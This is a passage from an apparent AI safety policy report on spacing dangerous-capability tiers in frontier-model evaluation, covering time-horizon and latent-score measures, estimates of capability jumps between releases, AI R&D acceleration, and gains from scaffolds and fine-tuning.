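The two corrections affect the buffer differently. If the usual logistic curve puts a model's 50% horizon too high, the model triggers a tier early, which is burdensome but safe. If the curve puts the 80% horizon too low, the model looks weaker than it is. A designer who reads an 80% pass mark off the curve should therefore add up to one doubling to the error term, E. Counting the tasks passed in the tier avoids this problem because it needs no curve.

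The choice of tasks matters even more than the choice of curve. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans 3.5 doublings, almost as many as the whole jump in the invented insider-threat ladder. A larger task suite brought the upper limit down from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

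Tiers spaced equally by doublings of human time may not be equally spaced in difficulty. The logistic method assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

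If two tiers are set at 4 and 15 minutes, nominally two doublings apart, most models that pass the lower tier will soon pass the higher one, and an evaluator might mistake this for an alarming jump. Today's models are well past this range, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the steady relationship between task length and difficulty should continue beyond the longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. Nobody has checked the part of the scale where a threshold of several weeks of work would fall.

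### Latent ability scores

Examiners face a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. Item response theory, the statistics behind many school tests, infers the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Both are "latent", meaning that nobody observes them directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks:

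score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger for a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73% and a model two units above scores 88%. The computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, provided other models link the tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, has since changed the fitting method to estimate uncertainty better.

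The units on this scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They also fitted a conversion to time horizons, in which one unit multiplies the horizon by about 40, or 5.3 doublings, so one doubling is about 0.19 units. The fit is good but not tight (R² = 0.85), so a designer can use it to compare ladders roughly but not to set a buffer.

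*BRIDGE* (2026) makes the same link for individual tasks. It estimates their difficulty from model results and calibrates those estimates to how long the tasks take humans, which avoids having to time people on every new benchmark.

The steps are equal only because the formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. A different S-curve would space the same models differently. Time horizons also depend on this assumption more than they appear to. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their latent ability scores to minutes, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the pair's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may in effect have shown latent ability scores converted to minutes.

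Latent scores are least reliable for the hardest tasks, where they matter most for a ladder. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) removed each of 12 models in turn from the analysis of several mathematics and coding benchmarks, and the estimated difficulties barely changed, with average correlations of at least 0.97. This is reassuring for tasks that some models pass and others fail. But when nearly all models fail a benchmark, the results give little information about how far away success is, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. On a ladder, the same error would make the threshold look further away than it is.

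A single score also hides a model's relative strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Evaluators who want a latent score for one dangerous capability should fit it to tests of that capability alone. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method for auditing benchmarks question by question, could help find the relevant questions in larger tests.

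METR now uses an index too, called the MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's 20 November update, includes it alongside time horizons. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An index suits such a suite because a latent score doesn't require a reliable human completion time for every task.

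For one threshold, an index of this kind is almost the trigger itself. Anthropic measures the doubled rate of progress in its AI research threshold against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR estimated that progress on the company's own benchmark index had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Measuring such rates accurately requires equal units across the index. If a unit at the top represents half as much real progress as a unit lower down, steady progress will look like a doubling of speed.

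### Skill levels and attack steps

Many threat models describe people, so it is natural to name tiers after them: novice, practitioner, expert. Passing a tier means the model can do what previously took a person of that level, or can help a less skilled person do it. Policymakers understand these tiers immediately, and the tiers relate directly to how many people could cause the harm. But the names only put the tiers in order. We don't know whether the step from novice to practitioner is larger than the step from practitioner to expert, so we can't add half a level of measurement error to a jump of one and a half levels. The boundaries are also open to dispute, as Anthropic found when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher.

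Evaluators can measure the distance between levels by giving people at each level the same tasks. If unaided novices need 16 hours for a task and practitioners need 4, the levels are two doublings apart on that task. Novices who need 8 hours with the model's help have covered half the distance to practitioners. If novices never succeed, evaluators have to compare success rates instead.

Counting the steps completed in an attack gives a finer scale. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a five-step attack 59% of the time and a ten-step attack 35% of the time. To complete half of its attempts, it must succeed at each step 87% of the time for five steps, 93% for ten and 97% for twenty. If the number of steps doubles, the model must therefore fail about half as often at each step to keep the same overall success rate. This could explain why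 the time a task takes a human predicts its difficulty, since longer tasks usually contain more steps, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests.

The steps in a real task are not equally hard. In the insider-threat example, nearly all the difficulty is in moving between machines, so a model that completes six of the eight steps may still be stuck on the hard one. A designer should weight the steps, for instance by how long each takes a human.

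Evaluators should also record complete attacks separately from partial ones, because the two measures can differ widely. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long office tasks on a computer, the best agent in mid-2026 finished 20.6% of the tasks but had a partial-credit score of 54.8%. The strong agents had similar partial scores, while their completion rates ranged from about 8% to 20%. Partial progress is useful for intermediate tiers because it appears early. For a trigger tier, the completion rate reflects the harm more closely.

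### Does the order of difficulty hold?

All these ladders assume that tasks harder for people are also harder for models. This is true on average for software tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time people took on a task accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rate across tasks. Human time was a better predictor of whether models would solve a task than one model's results were of another's.

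Human time orders individual tasks by difficulty much more loosely. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If human time fully captured difficulty, GPT-5 would have solved nearly all of these tasks about half the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. Repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas METR's baseline curve predicted about 60%.

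A failure at this level is therefore often due to a missing skill rather than bad luck. If an evaluator picks ten tasks at random from such a mixture, and the model solves the middle third half the time, its average score would typically fall between about 37% and 63% depending on which tasks were picked, even with unlimited attempts at each. The same model could therefore pass one version of a tier and fail another. It could also fail a tier while reliably solving a third of its tasks, which is enough for an attacker if one of those tasks is the one they need.

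Messiness also changes how tasks rank by difficulty. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work awkward, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. A real intrusion, with defenders responding and no score to check against, has many such features. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, a difference of about five doublings. A ladder built from clean tasks would trigger early by a similar amount if the harm required messy work. Triggering early is safer than triggering late, but the gap between clean and messy tasks could close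 without the developer noticing.

This order does not hold across domains. METR's 2025 comparison found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer through its screen. The original *OSWorld* paper traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, although clicking the right button is trivial for a person. The weakness has lasted. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, even though the slightly older Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours. Models are also weak at judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November update, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

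Some plausible measures of difficulty do not predict whether models succeed, even within a single domain. METR found that the length of a video barely affected how well models answered questions about it, and that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. On a set of hard science questions, the time humans needed stopped predicting success as models approached the maximum score. METR dropped the time horizon for a benchmark if, for most models, the odds of failure rose by less than a factor of 1.28 with each doubling of task length. Designers can apply this test to their own ladder using results from models they already have.

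The assumption that precursors come first is stricter, because it concerns what a model must be able to do before it becomes dangerous. How hard tasks are for humans cannot establish that. For example, a ladder's second tier might require operating a network scanner through its graphical interface, and its fourth might require carrying out a complete attack from the command line. Any human who could carry out the attack could also operate the scanner. But a model with poor mouse control might pass the fourth tier while failing the second, and a developer who stopped testing at the first failed tier would miss the model's ability to carry out the attack.

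The best way to keep tiers in order is to nest the tasks, so that a model cannot complete the harder one without completing the easier one. For example, a model cannot cross five machines in a row without moving from one machine to a second, so the order follows from the tasks and not from a guess about how models learn. This holds only if the harder task starts from the same position, with the same tools, and offers no shortcut around the easier step. Where nesting is impossible, evaluators should run every tier on every model, including tiers above one it has failed. If a model passes a harder tier after failing an easier one, they should treat that as evidence against the assumed order. Barnett and Thiergart's third case, in which the dangerous ability appears without its precursors, remains possible under any scale.

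### Matching the scale to the threat

These considerations point to a different unit for each kind of harm.

| Threat | Unit for the tiers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack in several stages | Steps completed, weighted by human time | Later tiers can contain earlier ones |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Skill level of the person who succeeds with help | The danger depends on how many more people could do it |
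| Automation of AI research tasks | Human time, on messy work as well as clean | The harm comes from replacing long stretches of expert labour |
| Faster AI progress overall | Latent score, tracked over time | The threshold is a rate |

The table omits effective compute because developers use it to schedule tests rather than to measure difficulty. A developer that spaces its tiers in human time and its tests in effective compute has to convert one into the other, and can only estimate the conversion rate from past models. If three successive models gained one, three and two doublings of time horizon for each doubling of compute, a buffer based on the average of two would be too narrow for another model that gained three. The designer should size the buffer for the largest of those ratios, and add a further margin when there is data from only three models.

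## Estimating how far capability moves from one model to the next

The jump, J, is often the largest term in the spacing rule, and a designer has to estimate it before it happens. The obvious starting point is the rate at which earlier models improved. If capability doubles every D months, then over an assessment interval of T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/D)

The exponent, T/D, is the jump in doublings, which is the unit the spacing rule uses. With a six-month interval and a seven-month doubling time, the jump is 0.86 doublings, or about 1.8x. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the jump is 1.67 doublings, or about 3.2x. METR has published both doubling times for models' time horizons, meaning the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

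### The measured rates

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR repeated the calculation in January 2026 with more and longer tasks. It calculated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record, which it rounds to seven months, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

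| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Jump in 3 months | Jump in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 0.5 doublings (1.4x) | 0.9 doublings (1.9x) |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 0.7 doublings (1.6x) | 1.4 doublings (2.6x) |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 1.0 doublings (2.0x) | 2.1 doublings (4.1x) |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 0.8 doublings (1.8x) | 1.7 doublings (3.2x) |

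METR changed the task suite between the last two rows, so they don't show a slowdown. The suite matters a good deal, since the January figure of 89 days was 109 days on the previous set of tasks. Errors in the human times matter less. When ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis treats those times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons of individual models changed much more.

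The choice of period affects the estimate most. The whole record gives a six-month jump less than half as large as the one from data starting in 2024. The long record has more data, but much of it describes models trained by methods that developers have since replaced. The recent rate is better for setting a safety buffer because underestimating J is more dangerous than overestimating it.

These rates are for software tasks with clear success criteria, and progress on other work can be faster or slower. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Naam notes that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. For 1 September, the extrapolation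 gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

A designer should therefore measure the trend on the ladder itself where possible, by running half a dozen older models through the current version of the tasks, with the best elicitation available for each, and recording which tier each one reaches. If the ladder is too new or older models are no longer available, METR's rate is a reasonable substitute for cyber and AI research tasks, but a poor one for biology, where nobody has shown that the same rate applies.

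### When one release departs from the trend

A trend spreads improvement evenly over time, but models are released every few months and improve by different amounts. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 shows how far a single release can depart from the average.

On METR's January suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours, slightly more than on the older suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, released 2.5 months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. This is 2.3 times as long, or 1.2 doublings. Over that period, a doubling time of 131 days would give 0.6 doublings, one of 3.6 months would give 0.7, and even one of 89 days would give only 0.9.

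The size of this step is very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean no improvement, and the high end would mean a gain of 3.6 doublings. The interval is wide because the suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left too few failures to show where its ability ended.

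Solving 14 of those 19 tasks is good evidence that the model was strong, whatever curve METR fits. It is less certain that the model departed from the trend. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, pointed out that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 lies close to a straight line through those of two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.2. Another commenter reported that some METR staff also suspected noise in the recent 50% figures. A developer with an 80% pass mark might have recorded Opus 4.6 as an ordinary release.

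Experienced forecasters can underestimate such steps. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a leading horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Cotra had already raised the prediction because growth might be speeding up. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6, Cotra's guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, which is two doublings above the original prediction and 1.3 above its 80th percentile.

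METR's January results make it possible to repeat the calculation for several earlier steps. The table compares each one with the 131-day trend.

| Step | Gap | Horizon | Doublings | Trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 months | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 0.5 | 3.3 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 months | 5 to 60 minutes | 3.6 | 2.2 | +1.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 7 weeks | 60 to 121 minutes | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
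| o3 to GPT-5 | 4 months | 121 to 214 minutes | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 months | 214 to 320 minutes | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 2.5 months | 5.3 to 12 hours | 1.2 | 0.6 | +0.6 |

o3 beat the trend by as much as Opus 4.6 did, so Opus 4.6 is not unusual. The largest gap above the trend, 1.4 doublings, built up over nine months and several releases, so each of those releases contributed at most that much.

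These differences are smaller than the forecast errors a designer would have made at the time, because METR fitted the 131-day trend afterward, using most of these same models. In April 2025 the published doubling time was seven months. At that rate, a designer would have expected 0.2 doublings in the seven weeks before o3, and o3 departed from that forecast by 0.8 doublings.

Some of each difference is also measurement error. The 95% interval for o3 alone, 74 to 201 minutes, is 1.4 doublings wide. A designer who adds the largest past departure to J and then adds the full measurement error, E, counts part of that error twice. Six steps are too few to reliably separate measurement error from real departures, and double counting errs on the side of safety, so accepting it is simplest.

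### What reasoning models added

The departures of 1.4 and 0.6 doublings coincide with developers' shift to reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024, and released o3 in April 2025.

In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The model picks up habits such as splitting a problem into parts, checking intermediate results and abandoning an approach that isn't working. These habits help most on long tasks, because halving the failure rate at each step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete. A model that learns to notice and repair half of its mistakes can therefore do tasks about twice as long without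 learning anything new about programming. One that repairs seven out of eight can do tasks about eight times as long, a gain of three doublings.

Effective compute can miss this gain almost completely. Developers often estimate it from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of ordinary text. Pretraining loss falls predictably as compute grows, so a developer can estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new model's loss. But reinforcement learning changes what a model does with a problem without necessarily making it better at predicting ordinary text. The loss and the effective compute estimated from it can therefore stay the same while the time horizon doubles several times.

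Counting the computing power that goes into reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem, because the amounts are small in the early stages. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, 1 of them for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold brings the total to 109, and increasing it a hundredfold brings the total to 199. Total compute has then only about doubled, so a developer who tests after every fourfold increase in total compute would not yet have to test.

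*METR Time Horizons* gives a rough idea of how far capability can move between tests. Before 2024, training compute and time horizons both grew by about 3x to 4x a year. In 2024 and 2025, horizons grew by about 10x a year, while compute costs rose no faster than before. A developer that tested after every 4x increase in training compute would therefore have seen time horizons double about twice between tests before 2024 and about 3.7 times afterwards, with no change in its schedule.

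Time horizons alone would overstate the acceleration. From GPT-4o to o3, the horizon rose from 5 minutes to 121, or 4.6 doublings in 11 months, compared with half a doubling in the previous 14 months. More than half of those 4.6 doublings lie between 5 and 30 minutes, in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly any harder for models, so the rise would look smaller on a scale with equal steps of difficulty. But *METR Time Horizons* finds that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't use human times, also began to grow about twice as fast in early 2024, so some of the acceleration would remain.

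The same post predicted that the boost would end in 2026 or 2027. In the invented training run, the third tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes the total from 199 units to 1,099, so developers can no longer make such an increase while barely raising the total. A commenter saw signs of this in the 80% horizons, which stagnated after GPT-4, rose steeply while developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to the earlier slope after o3. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 fit that account, since both were on or slightly below the trend. But a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 is still far shorter than seven months.

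The next new training method is likely to produce its first results with little compute, so designers should fully assess the first model from any new method, however little compute it used.

### Evidence that the rate is rising

If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, even a recent trend will be out of date. METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, trying to find out how much AI had sped up this research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, including results for unreleased models.

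METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, whose scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that ratio.

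The range widens to between 1.1 and 2.9 when METR analyses the benchmarks in other ways, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says this drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate their rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

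Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The published index supports some acceleration but doesn't show how much, so confidence in the factor of two depends partly on trusting METR's reading of data that outsiders can't see.

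The cause of the acceleration matters for spacing because it affects whether the higher rate will last. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

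Cotra estimates that research must go 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double without faster growth in compute. Anthropic's growth estimates from 2024 are consistent with this. Computing power grew 4.2x a year, or 2.1 doublings, while better algorithms and post-training together contributed 8.4x, or 3.1 doublings, for a total of just over 5 doublings a year. Raising that total to about 10 with the same growth in compute would require about 8 doublings a year from software, so software would have to improve 2.7 times as fast.

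Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so 2.7 times the output takes about 7 times the labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times for the start of the speed-up and perhaps 10 times now, because researchers use up easy ideas sooner when they work faster. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the gain at about 12 times.

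These figures are rough, but they show why the pace might keep rising. The AI systems that speed up the research are getting better, so each new model could shorten the wait for the next one. But the evidence for repeated acceleration is thin. METR has seen about one doubling of the pace at one company. In an earlier analysis of horizons up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, in which doubling times keep getting shorter.

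A designer with a trend from before October 2025 can apply METR's ratio to it. Six months at a 131-day doubling time is 1.4 doublings, and multiplying by the ratio of 1.9 gives 2.6 doublings, with a range of 2.1 to 3.9. This assumes the index and the ladder speed up together. The designer should not apply the ratio to the 3.6-month doubling time, which already includes models from 2026.

### Smooth growth and sudden breaks

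A past departure is a fair guide to future ones only if progress doesn't change pace suddenly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) argues from recent experience that it mostly doesn't. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which was good reason to expect very fast progress that year, perhaps time horizons of eight hours by August. They did expand it, and also finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but no very large jump followed. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours.

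Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Progress was faster than before, but not dramatically, and the data were also consistent with a one-time jump at o3 followed by ordinary growth. Greenblatt expected the next year to feel relatively steady.

*METR Time Horizons* interprets similar data the opposite way. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months makes horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months, so reinforcement learning moved models ahead by roughly two extra years of ordinary progress. If companies can discover methods that do this with a fraction of their training compute, they may discover another, and growth before the discovery will not help predict it.

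The steadier forecast has held up poorly since August 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. But a forecast of the rate can be wrong without any sudden break, and the Anthropic data don't settle whether one occurred.

Claude Mythos is a family of models larger than the Opus family. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. That reading doesn't fit the unreleased models, whose scores keep climbing faster than the old rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. The chart has too few points to settle how much of the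 gain came at once.

The combined reading seems the most plausible to plan for, since reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern, with an extra gain of one or two doublings on METR's scale followed by fairly regular growth. The record contains nothing like a jump of five or six doublings between neighbouring models, though it covers only a few years.

Progress that is smooth inside a laboratory can also look like a sudden jump to an outside evaluator. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and infers that each pair came from the same pretrained model at different stages of later training. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the index, about three weeks of progress at the current rate. A developer who tests at such stages sees a series of small gains, while an outside evaluator who tests only released models sees their total.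 METR doesn't have the capacity to test every notable release, so it sometimes sees the combined gain from two releases. Each needs a value of J that matches the models they test.

### A procedure for estimating the jump

The estimate has three parts, all in doublings on the ladder's own scale.

The designer first calculates the trend's contribution by dividing the longest assessment interval the schedule permits, rather than the intended interval, by the most recent doubling time. With a six-month interval and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trend contributes 1.7 doublings.

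The designer adds to this the largest amount by which any past step exceeded the trend. On METR's January suite, that is 1.4 doublings, from the period when reasoning models arrived. The designer should add the full amount even when the interval is short, because the figures don't show how much of it came in a single release.

The third part is an allowance for acceleration. A trend fitted to the past twelve months describes the pace at the middle of that period, six months ago. The middle of the next six-month interval is three months from now, so the two midpoints are nine months apart. If the pace doubles every year, it will rise over those nine months by a factor of 2^(9/12), or about 1.7. The allowance is then 0.7 times the trend, or 1.1 doublings. Assuming a yearly doubling is cautious. It roughly extends the acceleration METR found at Anthropic for another year, and a designer with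 evidence of steadier growth can use a smaller allowance.

| Part of the jump | 6-month interval | 3-month interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trend, at 3.6 months per doubling | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Largest past departure | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Acceleration, with the pace doubling each year | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| J, in doublings | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| J, as a factor | 18x | 6.5x |

The trend alone would give 3.2x over six months, so most of J comes from the other two parts. Testing every three months instead of every six reduces J by only about a third, because a new training method can produce its whole gain between two tests, however close together they are. If R is 1 doubling and E is 0.5, as in the invented insider-threat ladder, the buffer needs to be 5.7 doublings for six-month testing and 4.2 for three-month testing.

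Even this J is not a true maximum. If the next step is like the six past ones, each of the seven is equally likely to be the largest, so the next has a one in seven chance of setting a new record. Over the next four steps, the chance of at least one new record is four in ten. A new record won't always exceed the buffer, since the other parts of J may be larger than needed, but a developer whose threshold involves mass casualties would want a further margin. Whether to add half a doubling or a whole one is a matter of judgement, and the designer should state the margin separately so that others can dispute it.

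The estimate also needs revising after every assessment. The evaluators compare the jump they measured with the trend they wrote down beforehand, because a trend fitted afterwards would make the jump look more predictable than it was. If the model exceeded the trend by more than any earlier model did, that excess replaces the previous largest one in the calculation. The developer then has to widen the buffer by the difference, or shorten the next interval until the old buffer is wide enough.

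## Estimating gains that need no new model: scaffolds, longer runs and fine-tuning

A jump estimated from a series of releases leaves out gains that need no new model. A model that fails a tier in March can pass it in September because somebody has written a better scaffold, let the model run longer, fine-tuned it cheaply or connected it to a tool that did not exist in March.

Developers' policies call for assessments of new model releases, but a better scaffold arrives as one update among many. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a count of more than two updates a day for popular coding scaffolds, and a study in which 35 successive versions of one scaffold brought no significant improvement with the same model. Reassessing after every update would be impossible and mostly pointless, but nobody knows in advance which update will matter.

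Outsiders may also improve the model's performance. If they have a copy, through theft or an open release, the developer cannot withdraw it. The buffer then has to cover everything people learn to do with the model for as long as they use it, which may be much longer than one assessment interval.

A testing schedule tied to releases can miss even a developer's own changes to a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, received two versions of Claude Mythos Preview under the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the later version did better, completing a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

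### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for comparing such different improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Evaluators measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, then add the enhancement and measure the new performance, p*. They then estimate C′, the compute that would have produced p* without the enhancement. The gain is C′/C.

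For example, Toolformer is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 20x, or more than 4.3 doublings. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

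| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20x on facts and arithmetic | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9x on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| A scaffold that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Over 10x on programming | None | 80x |
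| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26x on mathematics | 0.05% | 200x |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10x on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Any one of those would have used up the remaining factor of 1.5 in Anthropic's 2023 buffer, at least for the skills it improved.

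These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from the papers that introduced each technique, and they had little confidence in any single one. Reasoning models also have some of the gains built in. They already work through problems step by step, so an allowance for prompting them to do so would count the same gain twice.

The unit has a deeper problem near the top of a ladder, where a model may be unable to do a task at all without a scaffold. There is then no meaningful way to say how much compute the scaffold was worth, so Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for several agents. It is also unclear how gains combine. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned data was worth more than 67x on mathematics, and adding a majority vote among many answers raised that to more than 2,000x. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and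 Joel tried to predict later gains in the same unit, but warned that their work contained a lot of guesswork.

### Large and small gains from scaffolds

In the best-known large gain, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, used the Naptime scaffold to raise GPT-4 Turbo's score on one part of CyberSecEval 2 from 5% to 71%. The model scored 100% over 20 attempts, according to SC Magazine's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*.

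Other comparisons have found almost no gain from changing the scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial coding scaffolds with METR's own, which have much simpler prompts and are not optimised for any one developer's models. METR recalculated the time horizons many times on random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither scaffold was clearly better. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex in only 14.5%, so METR's scaffold may have been slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

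One possible reason is that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively. In METR's tests, GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. METR also thought its connection to the commercial scaffolds was still rough and that extra prompting might have moderately improved the results.

METR got similar results when it replaced its test software, Vivaria, with AISI's Inspect and ran five models on the same tasks under both. GPT-4o changed the most. Its time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, or 0.6 doublings, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 minutes to 270, or 0.1 doublings. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, so even competent test software can lower a model's score slightly.

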